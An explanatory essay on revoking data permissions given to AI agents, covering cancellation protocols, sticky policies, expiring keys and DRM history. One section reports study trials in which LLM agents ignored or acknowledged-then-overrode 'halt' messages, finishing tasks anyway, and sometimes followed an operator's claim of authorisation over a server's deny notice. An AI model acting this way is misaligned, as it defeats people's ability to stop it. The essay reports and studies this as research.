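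The usual way to call off such work is to send a cancellation message. Two protocols carry much of the traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give tasks to another. Both treat cancellation as a request. As Zhu and Wang explain, MCP changes the task's recorded state at some point after the message, and A2A specifies an attempt to cancel. Neither guarantees that the underlying work has stopped, because a remote service may already be past the point where it can stop when the message arrives. Ana therefore can't conclude from a reply of "cancelled" that the work has stopped.

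In September 2026 Zhu and Wang proposed a protocol that would give Ana more information. It aims for what they call root-scoped quiescence, which is proof that one particular permission (the root) can no longer cause anything new to happen, while work under other permissions continues. Suppose Ana had allowed Ben's agent to email her photograph to the landlord. The agent has queued the email and asked a second agent, run by another company, to send a reminder with the photograph on Friday. On Thursday Ana withdraws her permission.

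1. The protocol begins with a cut. A permanent ledger retires the current version of Ana's permission. In the same transaction it freezes a list of all the systems that work under the permission could reach, and a list of the handoffs already on their way. From then on nobody can issue credentials or start subtasks under the old version. The queued email is still live at this stage.
2. Each service that could carry out an action under the permission installs a fence at the point where it accepts work, and from then on rejects anything that rests on the old version. The fences can't all go up at the same instant. If a mail service accepts the email after the cut but before its own fence, the email may go out, and the service must issue a receipt that records the order of events.
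3. Some work may have a second source of authority. If Ana had applied together with a friend, and either one's permission was enough to arrange a viewing, the viewing can go ahead after an explicit switch to the friend's permission. If the arrangement needed both, the friend's permission alone can't keep it going.
4. The protocol then accounts for work in transit. Every handoff between companies has an identifier, one record of its sending and exactly one record of how it ended: accepted, rejected at a fence, or expired. Without this step, Ben's provider could truthfully report an empty outbox, and the second company an empty inbox, while the request for a reminder was travelling between them.
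5. Each system signs a report on its own part, and a verifier combines the reports into one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the permission can cause no new action in any of the listed systems. "Not-Quiescent" means that the verifier has found something still open. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. The passage of time never turns either of the last two into the first.

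Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, and all 17 produced the results they had specified in advance. In the most informative of these, a worker process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then tried to carry out the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the action went through in both cases despite the acknowledgement. It also went through with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the service rejected the action both times, and did so again after a restart and when a second process was working from out-of-date information.

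They also wrote a separate program to check the records of each run. It agreed on all 17 and rejected all 44 records that they had deliberately altered, even though they had recomputed the digital fingerprints to make the forgeries consistent. These are tests of the protocol's logic. All the tests ran locally, with inert records in place of emails and payments, and no outside company took part. The results don't show whether a mail company would install a fence at the request of somebody who isn't its customer, which is a commercial question.

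Suppose the landlord has his own agent, running on software that answers no queries and offers no fence, expiry date or receipt. Zhu and Wang call this an opaque endpoint, and the protocol's verdict for it is Indeterminate. They show that no verifier could do better, because a history with an action still pending and one without can look the same from outside. Most of the places Ana's data reaches today are probably opaque in this sense, so an honest run of the protocol would usually end without a certificate, which is still better than wrongly reporting "cancelled".

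A certificate, when there is one, covers authority to act. Zhu and Wang expressly exclude reversing earlier effects and erasing information that somebody has already observed. This exclusion matters a great deal for Ana, because only some uses of her data depend on her permission. The email with her photograph does, so a fence can stop it. But when Ben's agent asks the next applicant to pay more for Ben's room because Ana would have paid £900, it acts on Ben's authority, which nobody has revoked. The protocol can therefore certify every listed system as quiescent while the agent goes on using what it learned from her.

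### Do agents obey a request to stop?

When nothing can block an agent, Ana depends on it obeying a message. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, June 2026) measured how often agents do. The message was a line of text from a server the agent was using, similar in purpose to robots.txt, the file websites use to ask automated visitors to keep out. "Deny" meant the agent should withdraw before starting, and "halt" meant it should stop partway. Neither message blocked the agents, which had valid credentials and harmless jobs, such as checking free disk space.

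| Model | Withdrew after "deny" | Stopped after "halt" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

A fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, registered the "deny" message in only three of 20 trials and went ahead in all three. The agents weren't simply reacting to the presence of a warning. In 176 trials with a milder message, either to slow down or just to take note, none of the agents that saw it withdrew. None passed the note on to its operator either.

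The halts failed in two ways. When the text arrived at the end of a command's output, where a server would naturally put it, the two OpenAI models never mentioned it in 20 trials. When Munirathinam put the same text into the conversation as a message, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials but still completed the job, running about two and a half more commands on average. In several trials, they finished the job before mentioning the halt. If Ana withdraws permission, Ben's agent could likewise miss her message in a long exchange, or acknowledge it and still send the email.

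Ben's instructions also matter. GPT-4o withdrew in all five trials of an earlier experiment, but went ahead in four of five when its prompt stated that the owner had authorised the check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed the server's notice over the prompt and withdrew anyway, though in only two trials. If Ben tells his agent that Ana has agreed, some models will follow his statement rather than a message from her.

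Munirathinam then used a small program, rather than the model, to decide when to stop. The program read the result of every tool call and ended the agent's run as soon as the halt text appeared. It stopped 120 of 120 runs across six models, and it never stopped a run that contained no halt. Without the program, the models stopped in 28 of 120 runs on the same task, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. The program's perfect score is expected, because it was designed to stop any run in which it found the text. It is close to the simplest form of UCON's "stopped" rule, with a check after every step.

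Most of these models were well behind the best available by the end of 2026, and newer ones may respond differently. The trials also concerned server administration and didn't put anyone's secrets at risk. But the comparison between asking a model to comply and enforcing the rule with a program should still apply, because the program gives the same result whichever model it is used with. The program only requires that whoever controls the agent's loop is willing to install it, which in Ana's case means Ben or his provider.

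The program was also crude because it looked for one fixed line of text and ended everything the agent was doing. Ben would probably not accept software that abandons his whole search for a flatmate because one applicant has withdrawn. To stop only the steps that use Ana's diagnosis, the software needs a record of which entries came from her and which permission covers them, and a plain note in an agent's memory doesn't include that information.

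## Sticky policies and keys that can be withheld

One way to keep that record is a sticky policy, a set of machine-readable conditions that stays attached to data as it moves between systems. Ana's policy might let Ben's agent use her diagnosis for the room talks only and require it to delete the diagnosis within 30 days. The policy alone doesn't stop Ben's agent from breaking those conditions. But if Ana's agent also encrypts the diagnosis and somebody other than Ben keeps the key, Ben's agent has to ask the keyholder before it can read the diagnosis, and the keyholder can refuse.

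### From labels to locked data

*Sticky Policies* (Pearson and Casassa Mont, 2011) traces the idea to work by Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner in 2002 on how companies manage customer data. Karjoth and his colleagues wanted people's privacy preferences to travel with their data so that every company that received the data could enforce them, but they proposed no strong way to bind the preferences to the data. In 2003, Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall suggested using cryptography to do this, with a third party that releases the key only to receivers who satisfy the policy.

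The 2011 account comes from EnCoRe, the British research project whose cases Agrafiotis and colleagues used to study types of revocation. An EnCoRe policy can limit what the data is used for, which computers may hold it and who may receive it next. Pearson and Casassa Mont give the example of a patient who wants only research teams to see her hospital record, wants them to delete it after three years, and wants a notice each time somebody passes it on. Each company publishes a list of the policies it supports, and she picks her conditions from that list and adjusts the details. Ana could therefore impose on Ben's agent only conditions that the agent's provider already supported.

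### How the receiver gets the key

Pearson and Casassa Mont call the third party a trust authority. It might be a consumer organisation, a company that certifies websites, or software the sender controls. The version described here uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can open it.

1. Ana's agent writes the policy, generates a random key K, and encrypts the diagnosis with K.
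2. It computes a hash of the policy, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even a comma. It joins K to the hash, encrypts the pair so that only the authority can open it, and signs the result. Ben's agent receives this sealed pair with the encrypted diagnosis and a readable copy of the policy.
3. Ben's agent sends the policy and the sealed pair to the authority, but not the diagnosis.
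4. The authority opens the seal and checks that the policy is the one Ana signed. Then it checks the receiver. It may demand a signed promise to meet the conditions, look Ben's provider up on a blacklist, or ask for attestation (a signed statement from hardware about which program is running). It logs the request and any promises.
5. If it is satisfied, the authority encrypts K and the hash for Ben's agent, which checks the hash against its own copy of the policy and decrypts the diagnosis.

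In symbols, with ‖ meaning "joined to", Ana's agent sends:

```
policy,  Enc(K, diagnosis),  seal,  Ana's signature on the seal

where  seal = Enc(authority's public key, K ‖ hash(policy))
```

Suppose Ben's agent changes "room talks only" to "any purpose" before asking for the key. The altered policy no longer matches the hash in the seal, so the authority withholds the key. The agent also can't make a new seal around the altered policy, because it doesn't know K and can't forge Ana's signature.

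Pearson and Casassa Mont also describe a variant that uses identity-based encryption, where any string of text can serve as a public key, including the policy itself. The authority generates the matching decryption key only when a receiver has met the conditions. If Ana withdraws permission before then, an honest authority never generates the key.

Ana has to trust the authority to honour her withdrawal. She can reduce that risk by splitting K into *m* shares, any *l* of which can rebuild it, and giving each share to a different authority. Her withdrawal then works if at least *m* − *l* + 1 of them honour it. With three authorities and a threshold of two, it still works if one ignores her. Her withdrawal is less reliable if she instead names three interchangeable authorities so that Ben's agent can use whichever is available, because each can release the whole key and all three have to refuse.

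### Withdrawing before and after the first release

Suppose the authority also keeps a list of withdrawn permissions and checks it before releasing a key. Ana's agent sends the locked diagnosis at 10:00, and Ben's agent leaves it unopened. At 10:20 Ana finds another flat and withdraws her permission, so when Ben's agent asks for the key at 10:30, the authority refuses. By now there are copies in the provider's logs, a backup and the landlord's mailbox, but nobody can read them, and Ana didn't have to know where they were. A small leak remains because the policy itself was readable. If it mentions medical data, Ben knows that she had something medical to disclose.

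Suppose that Ben's agent asked for the key at 10:05 and got it. By 10:20 it has compared the diagnosis with the floor plans, saved a note that this applicant needs the ground floor, and forwarded the locked version to the landlord. Ana's withdrawal still stops the landlord from reading the diagnosis, as long as Ben's agent didn't also send him K. It also stops Ben's agent from reading the diagnosis again if the agent discarded both K and the readable text after use. The withdrawal doesn't affect the saved note. Pearson and Casassa Mont concede that decryption breaks the binding, since the receiver then has the data in full and can act against the policy.

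| Degree of revocation | Ana withdraws before the first release | Ana withdraws after it |
|---|---|---|
| No further access | Achieved | Achieved for anyone who still needs the key |
| No further use | Achieved | Only for uses that need the key again |
| Erasure of copies | Locked copies remain, but nobody can read them | The same for locked copies, if no holder has kept K; readable and derived copies survive |
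| Removal of influence | The diagnosis has had none, though the policy may have given something away | Not achieved |

Even the late withdrawal leaves Ana better off than she was in the original talks, because the authority's log records when Ben's agent got the key and what it promised in return.

Ana's own agent could also act as the authority. It would revoke access by no longer answering requests for the key. Ana would get most of the benefit of erasure for copies that are still encrypted, without Ben's help.

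### What a signed policy proves

*An Integrated Formal Approach to Usage Control* (Bonatti, Sauro and colleagues, 2013) extends the signatures to a chain of receivers. Whoever passes the data on signs the whole package together with the name of the next recipient. If Ana finds her photograph with a stranger and the chain is still attached, she can check whether the first receiver attached the right policy and whether that policy allowed every transfer.

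The last recipient has signed nothing, so the chain doesn't prove that he received the photograph. He can also take it out of the package and pass it on with no policy at all. Bonatti and colleagues conclude that compliance is voluntary, and they ask how large a penalty would make cheating unprofitable. For a receiver who keeps data past its deletion date, their answer is:

```
penalty  ≥  value of keeping the data / chance that an inspector finds it
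```

If Ana's rent ceiling were worth £50 to Ben and an inspector had one chance in a thousand of finding it, the penalty would have to be at least £50,000 to deter him from keeping it. An inspector can detect a forbidden transfer in transit or in storage, but a forbidden copy only in storage. In the model, the smallest effective penalty for keeping data is therefore at least as large as the penalties on both parties to a forbidden transfer combined. Bonatti and colleagues worry that legislators would find such sums out of proportion to the offence. Their model describes a simplified illegal market in which everyone maximises profit, so it probably overstates the penalty needed to deter an ordinary landlord, who may also care about his reputation or about Ana.

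### Changing the policy once copies have multiplied

The binding that stops Ben from altering the policy also stops Ana from changing it on copies she has already sent. Pearson and Casassa Mont point out that a signature proves only what the person agreed to in the past. If Ana signs a policy on Monday and withdraws her permission on Wednesday, a backup that Ben's provider restores on Friday still contains the permission with a valid signature. *Sticky Policies*, an entry in the Privacy Patterns catalogue of privacy designs, lists as a drawback that a policy is hard to update once there are many copies.

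EnCoRe keeps a data registry that records where each person's data has gone, inside and outside the organisation, and which policies went with it. To revoke a permission, a user edits her preferences on the web page where she first set them. The system sends the change in batches to the other organisations in the registry, which can do the same for any organisations they passed the data to. Because of the batching, a receiver may keep using the data for a while after the user withdraws permission. A more serious weakness is that the change reaches only copies that somebody recorded. If Ben's agent pastes the diagnosis into an ordinary email to the landlord, the landlord won't be told that permission was withdrawn.

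Before sending data to a receiver without compatible software, EnCoRe assesses how well the receiver can protect the data for the stated purpose, and may leave out details or send only statistics. Similarly, if another agent can't process withdrawals, Ana's agent could tell it only that she needs step-free access.

The receiver could instead check for changes itself. Pearson and Casassa Mont were looking into trusted components that would periodically fetch the user's current preferences. Padget and Vasconcelos (2018), in *Fine-Grained Access Control via Policy-Carrying Data*, suggest keeping a single copy of the data and having every policy refer to it by its web address. Then nothing elsewhere needs updating, provided no reader makes a copy. A sensible compromise would be for Ana to sign the terms that won't change, such as the purpose, and to include in the policy an address where Ben's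 agent must check whether she still consents.

All of this requires each receiver to run software that can interpret the policies. P3P, an earlier attempt at a common language for privacy preferences, was meant to let browsers compare a user's preferences with a website's privacy policy. Padget and Vasconcelos report that work on it stopped in 2007 and that the reason given was a lack of support from browser developers.

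### Labels inside an agent's context

Agents make it harder to keep a policy attached to data because they rarely pass the data on in its original form. Ben's agent may have Ana's diagnosis, messages from three other applicants and two floor plans in its context window when it writes a summary of the week. Padget and Vasconcelos's policies can impose conditions on derived data, but software still has to link each new text to its sources, as it does with usage control.

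The cautious rule would give the summary every label attached to anything in the context. Ana's conditions would then cover the whole summary, and when she withdrew, Ben would lose his notes on the other three applicants too. The agent could avoid this by handling each applicant in a separate call to the model and giving each result its own label. But the model could then no longer compare the applicants directly, which may be why Ben wanted the summary.

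Office software raises a similar problem with sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential" on a document. If an AI assistant receives the label only as a word in the text, the label's effect depends on how the model responds to it. Munirathinam's halt trials suggest that it is safer for a program to read the label first and keep the document out of the model's context when the policy forbids its use.

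### Keys that expire

A sender can also arrange in advance for a key to be destroyed. *The Ephemerizer* (Perlman, 2005) addresses a problem with backups, which protect data from loss but make it hard to destroy. It proposes a server, the ephemerizer, that creates keys, helps people decrypt with them, and destroys each one on schedule. Once a key is destroyed, all the data encrypted with it becomes unreadable, including copies on forgotten backup tapes.

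In *File System Design with Assured Delete* (Perlman, 2007), she applied the idea to file storage. One key for each day over 30 years comes to roughly 10,000 keys, and every customer can share the same set. The ephemerizer also never learns what it is decrypting. The customer disguises the encrypted item, the ephemerizer decrypts it in disguise, and the customer removes the disguise:

```
U( D( B( E(M) ) ) )  =  U( B(M) )  =  M
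```

Here M is the item, E and D are encryption and decryption, and B and U add and remove the disguise. The method works because decrypting a disguised item gives the same result as disguising a decrypted one. The ephemerizer doesn't learn K, whereas a trust authority does when it opens Ana's seal. But the ephemerizer also doesn't need to know who is asking or why, so for these shared keys it can enforce only a date and can't restrict Ben's agent to a purpose, which a trust authority can do.

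Perlman also describes custom keys, which the customer can have destroyed or suspended at any time. A law firm could use one to erase a client's records when the client leaves. If Ana's agent used a custom key to encrypt everything it sent to Ben, she could revoke access whenever she liked instead of waiting for an expiry date.

An ephemerizer can fail by losing a key too early or by keeping one it was supposed to destroy. Perlman proposes using several independent ephemerizers and requiring a quorum of them for decryption. Nair, Dashti and colleagues (2007) reported a vulnerability in one version of the scheme and noted that existing designs could not check the integrity of the system using the data. Perlman acknowledges the more basic limit that her design does not stop a user from saving a decrypted copy.

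### Vanish and its defeat

Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues (2009), in *Vanish*, tried to avoid the special server because they doubted people would trust one. They cited Hushmail, an encrypted email service that had handed readable messages to the US government. Vanish splits each key into shares and scatters them across Vuze, a public file-sharing network of more than a million computers. The network discards stored values after about eight hours, and once too few shares are left, nobody can rebuild the key.

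Splitting the key made the timer more reliable. When Geambasu and colleagues stored a key in one piece, about 1% of keys disappeared early and about 5% survived long after the eight hours. When they split it into 50 shares, any 45 of which could rebuild the key, both rates fell below 0.1%.

Vanish was not designed to protect a sender from the recipient. Geambasu and colleagues assume that she trusts her correspondent not to print the message, as friends do when they use Signal's disappearing messages. Vanish could have protected Ana if someone had broken into Ben's mailbox a year later, but it could not have stopped Ben from keeping a copy himself.

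Vanish soon proved weak against outsiders too. In *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs*, Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues (2010) showed that they could recover the keys to more than 99% of Vanish messages. They joined the network under many identities and recorded the values other computers copied to them, which gave them the key shares before the network discarded them. Geambasu and colleagues had estimated that such an attack would cost $860,000 a year, but Wolchok and colleagues put the cost of their most efficient version at $5,900.

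The estimate was too high partly because of how the shares combine. If an eavesdropper catches each share with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least *k* of *n* is:

```
P  =  Σ (from i = k to n)  C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ
```

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* shares from *n*. If reading a message requires 45 of its 50 shares, an eavesdropper who catches 86% of the shares can read about a quarter of the messages, and one who catches 93% can read about nine-tenths. Geambasu and colleagues had treated the relationship as roughly linear, which obscured how little extra effort an attacker needed to go from reading some messages to reading nearly all of them.

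Vanish also needed Vuze to protect stored values from eavesdroppers, which Vuze's makers had never tried to do. Vuze makes up to 20 copies of each value so that file sharers can still find it when computers leave the network, and every copy gives an eavesdropper another chance to capture it. A private network would be harder to infiltrate, but its operator would be a trusted third party, which Vanish was supposed to avoid. Wolchok and colleagues also warned that a faulty timer can leave people worse off than no timer, because they may write things they would otherwise leave out. Ana's agent could make the same mistake if it treated an expiry date as a reason to disclose her diagnosis.

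### How long the cipher has to last

Withholding a key protects stored data only while the encryption holds. If Ben's provider keeps the encrypted diagnosis for twenty years and somebody breaks the cipher in the tenth, the authority can no longer protect it by refusing to release the key. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms, so Ana can't tell from the statement whether her data is at risk.

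Her package uses one cipher for the diagnosis and another for the seal. Breaking either one exposes the diagnosis, because the seal contains K. Her agent can protect what it sends from now on by switching to the newer standards, but she can't re-encrypt the copies that Ben's provider and the landlord already have. This hardly matters for the rent ceiling, but the diagnosis may need protection for the rest of her life.

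Ana can reduce this risk by limiting who holds the locked data. In Pearson and Casassa Mont's scheme, a sender can leave it with a storage company and give the receiver only a reference to it. Ben's agent would then have no copy until it fetched one, and if Ana withdrew permission before then, she could have the company delete the file. If Ben's agent has already fetched a copy, she should ask Ben to delete that locked copy too, even if he never got the key.

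## Digital rights management: what happened when receivers resisted

Ana can protect her diagnosis by withholding the key as long as Ben's agent has not yet received it. Sellers of films, music and games can't withhold the key, because paying customers need it straight away. Since the 1990s, sellers have instead tried to supply the key in a form that customers can use but not extract. This approach, called digital rights management (DRM), is the largest test so far of the premise that a receiver can copy whatever is readable on a machine he controls.

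### A key hidden in the buyer's own device

Ordinary encryption protects a sender and a receiver against an eavesdropper who doesn't have the key. In DRM, the receiver is also the person the sender wants to restrict. A studio encrypts a film and puts it on a disc. The customer's player contains a key, decrypts the film and shows it, but has no button for saving the decrypted version. The studio has therefore given the customer both the encrypted film and the key, and it relies on the customer not finding the key inside a device they can open and study for as long as they like.

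*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, describes the aims and weaknesses of digital rights management systems. They write that a customer must not be able to strip off the encryption and pass the file on, copy the player software to another machine, break the rules in the licence, or separate those rules from the content. Sticky policies have much the same aims.

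Biddle and colleagues expected someone to break every DRM system eventually, so they asked how many devices each break would affect. In a weak system, a method that works on one device works on all the others, a property they call "break once, break everywhere". In a strong one, an expert would have to start again with each device. They judged that most commercial systems were weak in this sense.

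### How long the locks lasted

DVDs went on sale in 1996 with an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two people who stayed anonymous released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. CSS used short keys, and one company had badly hidden the key in its player software. Studios couldn't repair CSS, because existing players had to keep playing existing discs.

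The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and electronics companies, wanted to put inaudible watermarks in songs so that players could recognise and refuse illegal copies. In September 2000 it invited the public to try to remove them. A team led by Edward Felten at Princeton reported that it had defeated all four watermarks. The recording industry warned the team that publishing its methods might be illegal, and the team withdrew its paper from one conference in April 2001 before presenting it at another in August.

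AACS, the scheme for Blu-ray and HD DVD, was designed with the failure of CSS in mind. If a player's key leaked, the industry could make new discs that the key would not open. In February 2007 somebody published a key that opened every disc then on sale. The industry changed the keys for new discs, but a replacement key leaked within weeks.

HDCP, which Intel developed, encrypts the signal between a player and a screen and lets the industry block individual devices. But the keys of all devices come from one master key, which somebody published in September 2010. Anyone with the master key can create a valid identity for a new device whenever the industry blocks an old one.

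Denuvo, which publishers build into PC games, has no single lifespan because its makers keep replacing it with new versions. The version lifespans in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*.

| Protection | Introduced | How it failed | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption (CSS) | 1996 | DeCSS, October 1999 | About three years |
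| SDMI watermarks | September 2000, for a public test | Researchers reported removing all four | About three weeks |
| AACS | 2006 | Key to all discs then on sale, February 2007 | Less than a year |
| HDCP | About 2000 | Master key, September 2010 | About ten years |
| Denuvo, first version | 2014 | First cracks | About a month |
| Denuvo, upgraded | By 2016 | Cracks on release day by 2017 | About a year and a half |
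| Denuvo, with its code further disguised | About 2018 | Full crack in 2019 | Weeks or months per game |
| Denuvo, later versions | From 2020 | Bypasses on release day in early 2026 | About five years for most games |

In *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, Schneier (2017) called Denuvo probably the best protection for computer games and noted that people regularly broke it within a day. He added that a new version might give publishers some relief. It did, and most Denuvo games stayed uncracked from 2020 to 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, apparently only two people were working on cracking them during those years. The premise about copying was still true, since those two could do it, but almost no other customer could.

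That changed quickly after December 2025, when a group called MKDev published a working demonstration of a new approach and explained it. Others built on it, and within months pirates had a version of *Resident Evil Requiem* an hour after its release. This method leaves Denuvo in the game and feeds it false information from beneath the operating system. Anyone who uses it has to switch off most of Windows' low-level defences, a risk some players will not take for a free game.

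Ana should therefore be cautious even about a lock with a good record. By November 2025 Denuvo had five years of success, but that record would have been little help in predicting what happened the following spring.

### The darknet prediction

Biddle and colleagues used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to copied CDs that friends pass around. They assumed that some users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link those people. Under these assumptions, one leak is enough to supply everyone else.

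They predicted that courts could shut down central services such as the early music-sharing service Napster, but not sharing among friends. They also thought sellers would probably earn more from unprotected goods. A customer can do less with a locked song than with a pirated one, so a stronger lock makes the legal product worse. Sellers would have to compete on convenience and price.

This was a good forecast for music. Apple dropped copy protection from iTunes store songs in 2009, and streaming services later won customers by being cheap and easy to use. But those services still encrypt what they send, so the industry could offer convenience without giving up technical protection.

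The forecast was less accurate for games. The first assumption depends on a supply of experts, and for about five years Denuvo kept that supply very small. If only two people can crack a game and neither does, the game never enters the darknet, however many people want a copy.

Biddle and colleagues exclude military, industrial and personal secrets from their analysis because the owners don't usually distribute them widely. Ana's diagnosis is such a secret. Millions of people want a new game, but only a few, perhaps an insurer or her next landlord, would want her diagnosis. Ben may have no reason to copy it and may not know who would want a copy.

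They also observed that even weak DRM works very well when people share only within small, isolated groups, since a leak in one group doesn't reach the others. That helps a film studio, which can ignore thirty people passing a film around among themselves. It helps Ana less, because if thirty landlords in her town share her diagnosis, she has lost most of what she wanted to protect.

### What a delay is worth

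Digital rights management (DRM) can be worth its cost even if it is eventually cracked. *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, by William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimates its effect on revenue. TechSpot describes the study as compelling evidence for DRM's value as a stopgap. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, Volckmann analysed 86 Denuvo games sold on Steam, the online game store, between 2014 and 2022. He estimated sales from user reviews and player numbers.

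A crack in the first week after release cost a game about 20% of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. A crack after twelve weeks made practically no difference. Slashdot reports an average loss of 19%, while heise online's *Games* reports a mean of 15% and a median of 20% for the first twelve weeks.

For a game that would otherwise earn £10 million, the first two figures imply that delaying a crack from the first week until after the sixth saves about £1.5 million, even if the crack then works permanently. The estimates rest on indirect measures of sales. Crackers may also choose popular games first, which could distort comparisons between games. But Tom's Hardware reports that the losses tend to begin when the crack appears, which a game's popularity wouldn't by itself explain.

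Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after the first twelve weeks with minimal losses. Publishers also have other reasons to remove it, and some do. Players complain that it slows games down, and a game that has to contact Denuvo's servers may stop working if those servers close. These problems affect paying customers but often not people with a cracked copy. Software that policed Ben's agent could similarly interfere with his search for a flatmate, even though he didn't intend to misuse anything.

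Ana's rent ceiling is like a new game in that it needs protection mainly early on. If a lock kept Ben from reading the figure until she had signed a lease elsewhere, it would have given her most of the protection she needed, even if he broke it the next day. A twelve-week delay would do little to protect her diagnosis, which would still be sensitive afterward.

### Devices that still obey the seller

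DRM has done better where sellers kept some control after the sale. One form of control is the ability to update a system after somebody breaks it, which Biddle and colleagues call renewability. Denuvo has survived for twelve years this way. But renewal protects the next release and doesn't recall copies of the last one. Ana's agent could likewise use stronger protection with the next landlord, but that wouldn't affect what Ben already has.

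Closed devices give the seller more control. The maker of a games console designs the hardware, decides which programs may run on it, and can exclude a modified console from its online services. Nobody published a way to run pirated games on Microsoft's Xbox One for about a decade after its launch in 2013.

Amazon's Kindle e-reader is also a closed device. In July 2009, after discovering that it had been selling unauthorised copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm*, Amazon deleted them from customers' Kindles. One customer, Antoine Bruguier, told Amazon that he wanted to keep *1984*. Of the four degrees, Amazon achieved erasure of the copies on those devices without needing the receivers' cooperation.

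Amazon's deletion is consistent with the premise about copying, which concerns machines that the receiver controls. Customers owned their Kindles, but Amazon could send commands to the devices. If Ana could send commands to Ben's agent, she could have it delete her photograph, but she still could not delete a copy that Ben had saved on his own laptop.

Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old student, had made notes on *1984* for school. Los Angeles Times' *Highlights from the '1984' lawsuit against Amazon* (2009) quotes his complaint, in which he said the notes survived in a separate file but were now useless. A reminder to use a certain paragraph means nothing without the paragraph. Derived copies in an agent's memory, however, tend to make sense without their source. A note such as "Needs the ground floor" is still clear after the medical letter it came from has been deleted.

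Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles", according to InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000*. Parekh's *Amazon Settles Kindle Digital Book Deletion for $150K* reports that Gawronski and Bruguier sued for breach of contract, computer fraud, and two kinds of wrongful interference with property. Under the settlement, Amazon promised not to delete books remotely from Kindles in the United States, with exceptions. These include refunds and failed payments, court orders, and protection against malicious software, according to Engadget's *Amazon clarifies Kindle book-deletion policy, can still delete books* (2009), which remarks that the policy had hardly changed.

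The lawsuit suggests that Ana would need Ben's agreement beforehand to delete data remotely from his agent. Ben's provider might be able to build a remote deletion function, but he would be unwise to accept it without limits. If Ana could delete anything she had ever sent, she could destroy messages Ben needed to defend himself against a complaint. Restricting deletion to a short list of permitted grounds, like the one in Amazon's settlement, would reduce that danger.

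### Recalling a document from a named reader

Companies use a version of DRM for their own documents, usually called enterprise rights management. It is the closest precedent for what Ana wants, because the sender knows who the readers are and there are few of them. Suppose that she and Ben both had access to Microsoft's system and that she sent him her medical letter as a Word document. It would work roughly as follows:

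1. Ana's copy of Word encrypts the letter with a new key. It attaches a licence that contains the key and lists who may do what, sealed so that only a rights server can open it.
2. When Ben opens the letter, his copy of Word sends the licence to the server.
3. The server checks his name and returns the key with his rights, for example "view" but not "print".
4. Word decrypts the letter, shows it to him and disables the print command.

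The rights server does the same job as the trust authority in a sticky-policy scheme. Ana can also revoke access by pressing a button. Microsoft's *Track and revoke access to your files* explains that someone who has already viewed a file can keep opening it until their licence expires, by default after 30 days. If Ben opened the letter on 2 March and Ana revoked access on 5 March, he could keep reading it until about 1 April. She could at least see on the tracking page that he had opened it.

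Revocation applies to a file's identification number, which copies can lose. If somebody uploads the letter to Microsoft's cloud storage and downloads it again, the new copy has a different number, and Ana's revocation doesn't cover it. According to Microsoft's *Track and revoke document access*, all the attachments to one protected email share a number, so revoking one revokes the rest. The feature works only with Office files, so Ana couldn't use it for an ordinary image file of her photograph.

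*How to Break Microsoft Rights Management Services* (Grothe, Mainka and colleagues, Ruhr University Bochum, 2016) showed that someone with permission only to view a Word document could make an unprotected copy without administrator rights on the computer. Ben's computer needs the key to show him the letter, and the same key can decrypt the letter for any other purpose. The "view only" rule was an instruction to the software that received the key, and other software could ignore it.

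Grothe and colleagues concluded that the system could enforce only all-or-nothing access. It did stop someone with no right to view the document from reading it, even if he had full control of his computer. As with a sticky policy, Ana's withdrawal would work if she made it before Ben first viewed the document.

They also found that a view-only reader could change a document and leave it looking like the author's own work. They argued that digital signatures could prevent this, but that someone entitled to read the file could always remove its protection. Microsoft accepted the findings and replied that limits on what a legitimate reader does with content are "not guaranteed by cryptography or other hard technical means".

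Grothe and colleagues left screenshots out of their analysis because they are too slow for stealing documents in bulk. But Ana's letter is only one page long, so a photograph of Ben's screen would be as bad for her as the most sophisticated attack.

Companies still have good reasons to buy these systems, because they can discipline an employee whose name the server has logged. Biddle and colleagues similarly argued that corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks for pirated goods. But Ben has no employer who would discipline him over Ana's letter.

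Microsoft now applies document rights to AI assistants too. According to Microsoft, if a label encrypts a file, AI apps will return its contents only to a user who has both the right to view it and a right called EXTRACT. In principle, Ana could let Ben read the letter but withhold EXTRACT, which would keep the letter out of his assistant's answers and prevent at least some of the derived copies.

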